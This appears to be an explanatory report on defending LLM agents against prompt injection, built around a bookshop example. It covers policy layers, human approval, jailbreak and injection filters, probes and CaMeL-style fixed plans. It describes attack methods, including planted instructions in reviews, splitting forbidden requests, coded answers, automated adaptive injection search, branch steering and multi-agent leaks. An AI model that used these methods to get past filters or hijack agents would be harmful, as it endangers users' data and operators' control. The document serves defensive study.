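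*Progent* (2025) describes a research system in which a model can write a separate policy for each request. When customer 5 asks about a parcel, the model might permit order lookups and forbid everything else. Such a policy allows the agent far fewer actions than a single policy shared by all conversations. After a tool call, the model can also decide whether the result justifies changing the policy, since a task sometimes needs an unexpected tool.

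*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a tool result containing hostile instructions may lead the model to relax the restrictions when it updates the policy. At the bookshop, the planted review could claim that the agent must send an email to finish its task, and the model might add `send_email` to the permitted tools. A safer version would let the model tighten the policy on its own but require it to ask a person before loosening it, although some legitimate tasks would then stop halfway.

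### Failing open and failing closed

A policy layer fails open if it lets calls through when something goes wrong, and fails closed if it denies them. Microsoft's toolkit fails closed if an error occurs while it evaluates a rule. But if a developer installs it and forgets to load any policies, it allows every call, and its dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". The sample policy on the project's front page also allows calls by default, so any action its author didn't think of will run. For production, Microsoft recommends a strict mode in which every permitted action needs its own rule.

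AgentCore Policy denies tool calls by default. It also has a mode that logs its decisions without blocking any calls. AWS recommends testing a policy in this mode before enforcing it, which is a sensible way to find rules that would block legitimate calls, such as the shop's parcel lookups.

For the bookshop, failing closed is clearly better. If the policy layer crashes, customers have to wait or write to the staff, which is annoying but does no lasting damage. The choice is harder for an agent that keeps machinery or a payment system running, because refusing every action can do harm too.

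Where the policy layer runs also matters. Microsoft's toolkit runs in the same process as the agent, so an agent that can execute code might be able to interfere with it. Microsoft recommends running each agent in a separate container, which isolates it from other agents and the rest of the system but doesn't by itself separate the agent from its policy engine. Aegis modifies the software libraries the agent uses to call the model, and does not defend against calls that avoid those libraries. AWS's gateway runs outside the agent's code, but AWS explains that it covers only the tool traffic that passes through it. The shop should therefore make sure that the tool server accepts requests only from the gateway.

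Rubinlake reports that independent testers published 15 ways around Microsoft's toolkit, while calling its architecture sound in theory. The toolkit was only a few months old at the time, and Rubinlake found no documented production use. An organization that adopts it should keep its database permissions as strict as they would be without it.

### Asking a person

Some calls are too useful to forbid but too risky to run without human approval. A sample rule for Microsoft's toolkit requires two people to approve any deletion within 30 minutes. Aegis pauses the agent, shows a reviewer the tool, its full arguments and the warning signs Aegis found, and waits up to five minutes for an answer.

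Approval works only if the reviewer thinks about each request, which gets harder as the number of requests grows. Suppose a large shop's agent makes 10,000 calls a day, one of which is an attack. If the policy layer holds 1.2% of harmless calls for review, the share that Aegis stopped by mistake, the staff will see about 120 false alarms for every real attack. At a minute each, that is two hours a day spent approving harmless calls. After a few weeks, a tired reviewer may well allow the attack too, a problem known as approval fatigue. Adding a second approver doesn't help much if both are equally tired.

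The best remedy is to ask for approval less often. Rules should settle the routine cases, and a pattern that keeps producing false alarms on one tool needs an exception for that tool. Yuan and colleagues propose such an exception for queries with `OR`.

The shop also has to ask the right person to approve a call. A member of staff can judge whether deleting 400 old orders is normal, but only customer 5 knows whether they wanted a new delivery address. Whoever is asked needs to see the consequence in plain words, because "Send all future parcels to 12 Mill Lane" is much easier to judge than an `UPDATE` command.

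Each approval should also apply to only one specific action. *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) recommends binding approvals in this way and recording the decision on each request, as protection when the model follows an injected instruction. Under AWS's rule for share sales, for example, an approval to sell 100 shares doesn't permit the agent to sell 1,000. If the bookshop recorded only that customer 5 had approved "an address change", planted text could make the agent submit a different address after the customer clicked to approve.

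## How well do filters catch jailbreak and injection prompts?

The bookshop's policy layer held the agent's email to a stranger without anyone recognising the planted review as an attack. A filter, by contrast, is meant to detect the attack itself by labelling suspicious text or actions. Other software then drops the text, blocks the action or alerts someone. Filters are popular because a company can add one without changing its model or tools. Some catch more than 95% of attacks in their developers' own tests, but they do far worse against attackers who keep adjusting their text.

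### Four kinds of filter

| Kind | What it examines | Where it sits | What it might flag in the bookshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern list | The characters in a message, tool result or argument | Anywhere text passes through | A review containing a well-known attack phrase |
| Trained classifier | A passage of text, compared with what it learned from labelled examples | Before text enters the prompt, or after the model writes | A review that resembles known attacks |
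| Judge | The user's request alongside the agent's reasoning or proposed tool call | Between the model and the tool server | An address change when customer 5 asked only about a book |
| Probe | The model's internal activity as it processes text | Inside the software that runs the model | Activity typical of a forbidden conversation |

Pattern lists need the fewest resources of any filter and are the easiest to get around. David C advises developers to be wary of any defence that blocks known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Denylists of SQL words had a similar weakness, but plain English lacks SQL's fixed grammar, so the author of a phrase list can't tell how much is missing from it. A list can also block an honest customer who asks the bookshop about prompt injection and quotes a famous example. Patterns work better on text with a fixed form,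 such as card numbers.

### Classifiers trained on known attacks

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit that Meta also uses in production. It has three main parts. Prompt Guard 2 is a classifier that scans incoming text. AlignmentCheck is a judge model that monitors the agent's reasoning. CodeShield checks code the agent writes, and would flag the half-written query behind the bookshop's old account page. Developers can also add their own patterns.

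Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* shows how Prompt Guard and AlignmentCheck work together. In its example, an AI travel agent opens a review site where an attacker has hidden instructions to send the user's chat history to another website. If Prompt Guard detects the hidden text, LlamaFirewall drops the page. If it doesn't, AlignmentCheck may still detect that the agent has switched from planning a trip to summarising the chat, and halt the agent before any data leaves.

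Prompt Guard 2 is a small language model with 86 million parameters. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* reports that it caught 97.5% of English jailbreaks in a private test, at a threshold where it also flagged 1% of harmless prompts. It takes about 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a smaller version takes 19 milliseconds. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* lists it at $0.04 per million tokens, so scanning a million tool results of 500 tokens each would cost about $20.

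Prompt Guard 2 labels text as malicious only if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version also had a label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped that label because it was too broad to be useful. A planted review that politely presents an address change as part of the ordering process could therefore fall outside Prompt Guard 2's definition of malicious text.

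Detection rates also depend heavily on the test. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen classifiers on the kind of text that agents receive. Much of it came from two public test sets, AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel, banking and chat tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a model, which produced results known to be harmless, then planted attacks and ran the same calls again. In τ-bench, the attacks went into product names, which an outside seller could write. A third test set, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and code.

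The table shows five of the classifiers. For the detection columns, Liu set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of the harmless text in that test.

| Classifier | Harmless results flagged by default, AgentDojo | Harmless results flagged by default, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
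| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard scores well on BIPIA but catches almost no attacks on AgentDojo at the same false-alarm rate. At its default threshold, it would stop about 60% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, because a task usually involves several tool results and a false alarm on any one of them stops the task. For example, PIGuard classified a bank's message confirming a password update as an attack with very high confidence.

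Training data seems to explain much of this. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, and PIGuard was no better at detecting them inside tool results than instructions missing from its training set. Horizon-Labs's training set shared no data with the three tests but included text in the form that agents receive. So the bookshop should test a filter on its own tool results, and train it on them if possible. These figures are all for fixed attacks, and Liu treats them as upper bounds on what the classifiers would catch from an attacker targeting them.

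### Comparing the action with the request

A judge is a second language model that checks whether the agent is still doing what the user wanted. This could help with the hardest case for the database, in which a planted review leads the agent to change customer 5's address, because a judge can detect that customer 5 only asked about a book.

Google Cloud offers a judge of this kind, called semantic governance policy. It handles a tool call as follows:

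1. The agent's model proposes a tool call.
2. A gateway intercepts the proposal before it gets back to the agent, and sends it to the policy engine with the user's prompt, the chat history, the available tools and the company's rules in plain English.
3. A language model checks whether the call matches what the user asked for, and whether it obeys the rules.
4. If the call passes both checks, the agent receives it as usual. Otherwise the engine replaces it with a denial and a reason, which the agent can pass on to the user.

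In one of Google's examples, a user asks for a calendar summary and the model proposes sending an email, which the engine rejects. In another, a company forbids automatic refunds above $75 and a customer asks for $89. A judge suits the calendar example well, but an ordinary policy rule is probably better for enforcing a refund limit.

Intent matching can't protect the shop from its own customers. If customer 5 asks for customer 6's address, a call that fetches it matches the request, so only the company's rules or the database's permissions can block it. Vague requests are also difficult, because a user who tells an agent to read new emails and "process what you can" has arguably authorised almost anything requested in those emails. If the chat history includes tool results, the judge will also read the planted review and may be misled by it. Google Cloud presents the service as an addition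 to access controls, not a replacement, and gives no detection or false-alarm rate for it.

AlignmentCheck, the judge in LlamaFirewall, used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of Meta's results, it caught 83% of attacks in a private data set and raised false alarms on 2.5% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without any filter, 3.3% with Prompt Guard 2 and 1.7% with all of LlamaFirewall. Even if these figures held up elsewhere, a 2.5% false-alarm rate would interrupt a busy support agent many times a day.

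Liu also tried two small general-purpose models as judges, showing them the user's request and one tool result. The judges caught 54% to 78% of attacks on the two agent test sets, fewer than the best classifier, and at most 15% on BIPIA. A judge's results depend a great deal on the exact question it is asked. Liu asked whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested, but many of BIPIA's attacks only change how the agent answers, for example by reversing the text.

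### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its best-known filters for a narrower problem, to stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining school chemistry, for instance, but forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes example conversations for both kinds. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples and disguises some with known jailbreak techniques.

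Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's message. The other estimates, after each token the model generates, how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if that likelihood gets too high.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifier-guarded model, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on the vast majority of questions in the area tested. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version refused over 95% of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

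Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways around this design. An attacker could split a forbidden request across harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless without the question. Their new system therefore checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Doing this with a full classifier took 50% more compute than the old system, so the researchers added a probe as a first stage that needs little compute.

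When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe turns these into a probability that the conversation is harmful:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights learned from examples. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and applies the function σ, which maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

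Training a probe takes care because one odd word can produce a high score and a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight to the places where its scores were already highest. In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final decision uses both scores.

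In a December 2025 trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.073% for the old design. That is a modest improvement in refusals, but the extra computing fell to 3.5% of its previous level. Red-teamers (people hired to attack a system as a test) found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the old design. At the old rate they would have found about four, so the result is encouraging, though a single discovery is weak evidence. Using automated tools and a lot of effort, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version that lacked the probe.

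These classifiers would stop customer 5 from getting weapons advice out of the support agent, but not from getting customer 6's address. A shop that rents its model also can't add a probe unless the provider gives it access to the activations. More fundamentally, prompt injection in agents is "an authorization problem, not a content problem", as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) puts it. A classifier can recognize instructions for making a nerve agent by their content because they are dangerous in any conversation. But a request to change an address is routine when it comes from customer 5 and an attack when it appears in customer 9's review.

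### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Most of the detection rates above come from fixed collections of attacks, but a real attacker sees what fails and tries something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks that adapted in this way. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the originally reported success rates were mostly near zero.

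Three of the defences add wording to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from outside text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds a passage optimised by software to resist jailbreaks. Against the first two, a fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks on RPO succeeded 96% or 98% of the time, depending on the method. Another three defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model itself. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2%, but adaptive attacks raised it to 96%.

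Two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden word while it reads the suspicious text, which a hijacked model is expected not to do. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and flags an attack if the agent makes the same tool calls. The researchers got past Data Sentinel in every case. MELON failed 76% of the time on one model when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

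The remaining four are filters: Protect AI, PIGuard, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor. For these, Nasr and colleagues used an automated search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. One model wrote candidate injections, the software tried them on the defended agent, and another model scored how close each had come. The best candidates went back to the first model for improvement, for up to 800 attempts per scenario. The search also saw the filter's verdict and confidence score. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

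| Filter | User tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Scenarios broken by adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard performed best against the attacks, but it also cut the number of tasks the agent completed almost in half. Prompt Guard barely affected either the agent's work or the attacks. Meta, however, found that Prompt Guard prevented 81.2% of attacks on AgentDojo. Meta had chosen a threshold that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%, which may explain some of the difference.

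Many of the successful attack prompts read like ordinary business notices and gave no sign of overriding the user's instructions. A filter strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of harmless text. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

The search needed only one success to break a scenario, and it could see the filter's confidence score, which few live systems show an attacker. But an attacker can download Prompt Guard, PIGuard or Protect AI and practise on a private copy. People also succeeded with less information. In a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, they collectively broke all 29 scenarios that could be compared with the search, while the search broke 69% of them.

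Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that less than 1% of attacks taken from a public contest now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then had teams of AI agents search for new injections and share their findings, and these injections still succeeded reliably. Stronger attacking models did better against every target. The researchers switched off the filters around Gemini, so their results concern the models alone. But the attacks aimed to trigger harmless, irrelevant tool calls, in which a filter that looks for malicious content would have little to detect.

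Policy layers need scrutiny too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* points out that researchers have also mostly used fixed attacks to test defences that check actions.

### Rare attacks and repeated attempts

Even a filter with excellent test scores can be hard to use, because attacks are rare. Suppose a large company's agents make a million tool calls a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless calls:

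- Attacks caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.001%, or one call in 100,000.

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's monitoring system, which covers more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. An inexpensive model screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a second model, which investigates and can look up a tool's source code or the company's policies. The team prioritised avoiding false alarms over catching every attack. On a test set based on Uber's own records, the system caught 67% of 42 attacks and flagged none of 260 harmless tasks. Three rival systems, including LlamaFirewall, flagged up to 40 of the harmless tasks.

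Zero false alarms out of 260 is a good result, but the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean around 100 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. The same system caught every attack in AgentDojo, another sign that public test sets are easier than real company data.

Attackers are more likely to get past a filter if they can try repeatedly. If a filter catches 95% of attempts, each independently of the others, the chance that it catches all of 50 attempts is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 92%. That chance passes 50% after only 14 attempts. Even if the filter catches 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is about 39%.

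Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who sends the same text 50 times will probably get the same verdict each time, but someone who learns from each failure will get past the filter more often than calculated. A prompt that gets past the filter can still fail, because the model may ignore the instructions or the database may reject the query.

### What a company can do with a flag

The 92% figure assumes that nobody reacts to the failed attempts. If the bookshop suspends an account after three flagged messages, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 14%, because one of the first three tries has to get through. Most changes to the filter itself would lower the chance much less.

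Suspending customers after three flags can shut out innocent people. False alarms tend to repeat, as with the harmless password message, so three flags may only mean that a customer has asked an ordinary question three times. In an indirect attack, the flag appears during customer 5's conversation although customer 9 wrote the text. The shop therefore has to record where each piece of text came from, or it will suspend customer 5, the victim. A patient attacker can also get around a suspension by opening new accounts, or practise on a downloaded filter so that the shop never sees most of the attempts.

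Alerts are useful even if the filter blocks nothing. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, including failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failures may reveal it early. Uber's monitoring software collects records only once an hour, so it can't stop most attacks in progress. It still found hundreds of passwords and other credentials that had leaked outside the company's network. The team used those findings to build a separate check that blocks such leaks as they happen.

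Filters also make attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues consider them useful because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers, but only as a limited part of a wider defence. They add little work for an attacker with an automated search, who needed a median of 46 attempts against PIGuard instead of 13 with no filter. They can hinder jailbreaks more, because disguising a request also makes the model worse at answering it. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

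Since most flags are false alarms, the response to a single flag should be mild. If the filter flags a review the agent has just read, the bookshop can let the conversation continue but require customer 5 to confirm any address change or email until it ends. A false alarm then adds one extra click for customer 5.

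## Can an agent be built so that injected text cannot steer its queries?

A filter protects the bookshop only if it recognises the planted review. Several research groups have tried to build agents in which a hostile review can't choose the next action, even if it goes undetected. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so their six patterns limit what an agent can do.

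| Pattern | At the bookshop | What a planted review can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "show my latest order", and the result goes straight to the customer | Nothing to the model, which never reads it |
| Plan, then execute | Before reading any data, the model commits to two calls: fetch the reviews, then email customer 5 a summary | Distort the summary, but not add a call |
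| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each review and answers only yes or no to "Does this buyer report a download problem?", and ordinary code counts the answers | Falsify one answer |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools but never reads reviews, and another reads them but has no tools | Corrupt the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a whole program, which can call tools and the model that reads reviews | Corrupt the extracted values |
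| Context minimisation | The model turns customer 5's message into a query, and the software deletes the message before the model writes its answer | Mislead the model as before, because this pattern guards only against the customer's message |

The action selector is the safest choice for simple lookups, but the model can't explain a result or use it in another step. A plan made in advance allows more, and it stops customer 9's review from changing customer 5's address because the plan contains no `change_address` call. The review can still make the summary say that the book is out of print.

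### A SQL agent that never reads its results

One of the paper's case studies is an agent that answers business questions, such as how salaries are distributed in a department. In the naive design, the model writes a query, reads the rows, writes Python code to analyse or chart them, and repeats these steps until it returns a final answer. Users don't need to know SQL or Python, but an attacker who controls the question or some of the rows could steal or destroy data, run harmful code, or waste resources until the server crashes.

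In the safer design, no model reads the rows:

1. The model reads the question and writes a query.
2. It writes Python code to process whatever the query returns.
3. Ordinary software runs both and shows the user the result.

A planted instruction in the database now has no model to influence. The cost is that the agent can't judge whether the data answers the question. Suppose a manager at the bookshop asks which books customers return most, and the model writes this:

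```sql
SELECT title, COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE status = 'returned' GROUP BY title
```

If the shop records returns as `refunded`, the chart will be empty. An ordinary agent would detect the empty result, look up the status values and try again. In this design, the manager has to notice the problem and rephrase the question. A developer could let a model check the answer, but hostile rows might influence that check, so the researchers consider asking the user instead.

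Under this design, a malicious question from the user could still lead the model to write harmful Python. The researchers would therefore run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. The sandbox doesn't make the agent less useful, but the code can still explore it, and charts can still leak data. Asking the user to approve every data transfer would soon cause approval fatigue.

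This design works well for a reporting tool but less well for a support agent, which has to understand what people write in their tickets.

### CaMeL: a fixed plan and labelled data

The dual LLM pattern, proposed by Willison in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), lets an agent use untrusted text while keeping it away from the model that makes decisions. The model that reads hostile text can't call tools, but it can return a false value, which the planning model then uses without seeing it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, builds on the pattern and fixes this weakness with a system called CaMeL.

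Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a request to find someone's address in an email and send him a reminder. A similar request at the bookshop might come from a manager who wants to email the sales figures to the accountant, whose new address is in the latest message in the inbox. CaMeL would turn it into a program like this:

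```python
message = get_latest_message()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the accountant's address", message)
sales = run_query("SELECT title, COUNT(*) FROM orders GROUP BY title")
send_email(recipient=address, body=sales)
```

CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The planning model writes the program from the manager's request and the tool descriptions. It never sees the message, the address or the sales figures.
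2. An interpreter made for CaMeL runs the program line by line. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it, so `message` gets a label for untrusted text and `sales` gets one for staff only.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts the address. The interpreter labels `address` as untrusted too, because it came from `message`.
4. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is unknown, it can ask the manager.

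If an attacker sent the latest message, text planted in it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, but the rule stops the email. The planted text also can't add a second email or a deletion, because the program has already been written. This resembles a parameterised query, whose structure is complete before any outside value arrives. CaMeL's labels also record where each argument came from, which a rule about a single tool call usually can't take into account.

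The rule would also stop the email if the accountant's new address were genuine, because the interpreter can't distinguish a genuine address from a fake one, so the manager would have to check. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and that users may tire of approving actions. The design also helps privacy, because the company that hosts the planning model never sees the sales figures, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the shop's own computer.

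### How far the guarantee reaches

Because the plan is fixed, untrusted data can't add a path to the program. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this control-flow integrity. The data can still affect which existing path the program takes, which is known as branch steering. For example, if the manager asks the agent to refund any customer whose ticket reports a damaged book, the plan will contain a refund, and a false ticket can trigger it.

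In an extreme case, the plan can give the attacker control over nearly everything the agent does. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL without its label rules on the task of reading a file and following its instructions precisely. In two trials, the planning model wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named, so the file's text determined what the program did even though the program itself never changed.

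Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the labels. Suppose a program should keep a customer's balance secret:

```python
small_balance = True
notify = True
if balance > 1000: small_balance = False
if small_balance: notify = False
if notify: send_email("outsider@example.com", "Large balance")
```

With a large balance, the third line changes `small_balance`, and CaMeL labels it as secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `notify` keeps its original, public label. The email goes out and reveals that the balance is large. An attacker would first have to get such code into the plan, which is difficult when the planning model reads only the user's request. Another gap seems more worrying in practice. CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted if a program inserted it into a longer string, which ordinary programs do all the time.

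Their alternative is a small programming language, LLMbda, with a computer-checked proof about its labels. Roughly, the proof shows that if two runs differ only in data an observer may not learn about, the observer sees the same results with the same probabilities. It doesn't cover what the observer can learn from whether the program finishes. The same mathematics applies to untrusted text, which can't affect a value the program labels as trusted unless the program explicitly permits it.

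CaMeL can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to each of three agents and asked the first to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. It got the data from a SQL agent and put the summary, which included text planted in the database, into its instructions to a notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated all of those instructions as a trusted request and added an email to an outsider. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

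Even when applied to each agent separately, CaMeL stopped the attack in *OMNI-LEAK* in all five trials. The attack relied on planted text to make the SQL agent query a private table, but the agent's plan contained no such query.

### AgentDojo, and what security costs

Most of these systems report results on AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built to measure both security and usefulness. It has simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack channels, with 97 user tasks such as paying a bill from a file. An attacker's goal might be to send money to the wrong account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment:

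| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| **Total** | **97** | **27** | **629** |

Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Ordinary code checks the final state of the accounts and inboxes, because a hostile message might also manipulate a model used as a judge.

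CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. According to Garby and colleagues, two attacks succeeded in the original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a document specified. The other was arguably a scoring error, since the agent had only quoted a hotel review.

Later comparisons by other teams confirm CaMeL's security but also show major drawbacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) presents a system that keeps the ordinary loop of tool calls. It compares this system with CaMeL and with Progent, in which a model can write a policy for each request. Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with Randori, an agent written in their own language, on the banking tasks. The banking figures below are for GPT-5.2, with three runs per task, and count only completed runs for CaMeL.

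| Test | System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of AgentDojo | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| All of AgentDojo | Progent | 24 of 629 | 59 of 97 (61%) |
| All of AgentDojo | SecureClaw | 4 of 629 | 59 of 97 (61%) |
| Banking | CaMeL, no label rules | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Banking | CaMeL, with label rules | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Banking | Randori | 2 of 432 | 36 of 48 (75%) |

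The utility figures are rough, because there are only 16 banking tasks and SecureClaw had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it. But the label rules also cut CaMeL to 18 of 48 on a second model, so the loss in utility is probably real.

The rules prevented only one more attack in this test, and Garby and colleagues offer an explanation. In 97 of the 144 banking pairs, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a sensible plan for the user's task, so a fixed plan is generally enough to stop it. Only the other 47 pairs test the rules. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would probably concentrate on corrupting values, which AgentDojo's standard attacks aren't tailored to do.

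A planner that never sees the data also has practical difficulties. It must know the format of each tool's output before the tool runs, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add those formats to the tool descriptions. Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance, such as a purchase from a shopping site that unexpectedly asks for a verification code. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, has many such tasks, and its developers reported that CaMeL completed none of them.

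### Getting some of the usefulness back

Randori recovers much of the loss by letting the planning model mark particular data as trusted. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, for example, the plan can accept the payment details from that file. The model makes this exception before reading the file, so text in the file can't trigger it. Randori also tests its program on invented data first, so it can correct mistakes without reading hostile text.

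The exception can let attacks through. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without exceptions, Randori blocked these attacks but also could not do the legitimate task. No label can block the attack and still allow the task, because the user has asked the agent to follow the file's instructions.

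*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma et al., 2026) describes GAAP, a system that lets the agent make a new plan after reading results. GAAP tracks private data through each plan and asks the user before disclosing an item to a new recipient. It saves the user's answers, which cut the average number of questions per task from 3.8 to 1.5. GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent and 10% fewer on AgentDyn. It blocked every attempt to steal data in the researchers' own tests.

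GAAP cost 2.9 times as much to run as the unprotected agent, and an average task took 188 seconds instead of 28, which is probably too long for a customer waiting for a parcel update. More importantly, GAAP protects only confidentiality. Planted text could still make the agent cancel customer 5's order, as long as this didn't disclose private data to someone new.

Fixed plans may reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks. Running CaMeL on each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate data channel in multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent,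 and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. However, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so these attacks are too weak to show how much CaMeL protects the strongest models.

There has also been progress with agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), a system called COBRA completed 36 of 86 tasks, compared with 22 for an earlier CaMeL-style system, though it still failed more than half.

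### Tracking data inside the database

In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) object that design patterns confine agents to queries their developers foresaw. They would rather let an agent write any query and have the database control which data can flow into the result. Their objection applies well to the action selector but less well to CaMeL or the safer SQL agent, which can write a new query for each request, though only before seeing any data.

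The proposal relies on provenance, a record of which stored rows contributed to each row of a result. If a query joins an order to a review, the result row comes from both. A policy can then set conditions on the contributing rows. To keep planted text out of prompts, the bookshop would add a column named `sanitized` to its reviews, set to false until a review passes some check, and write this policy:

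```
POLICY OVER reviews
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

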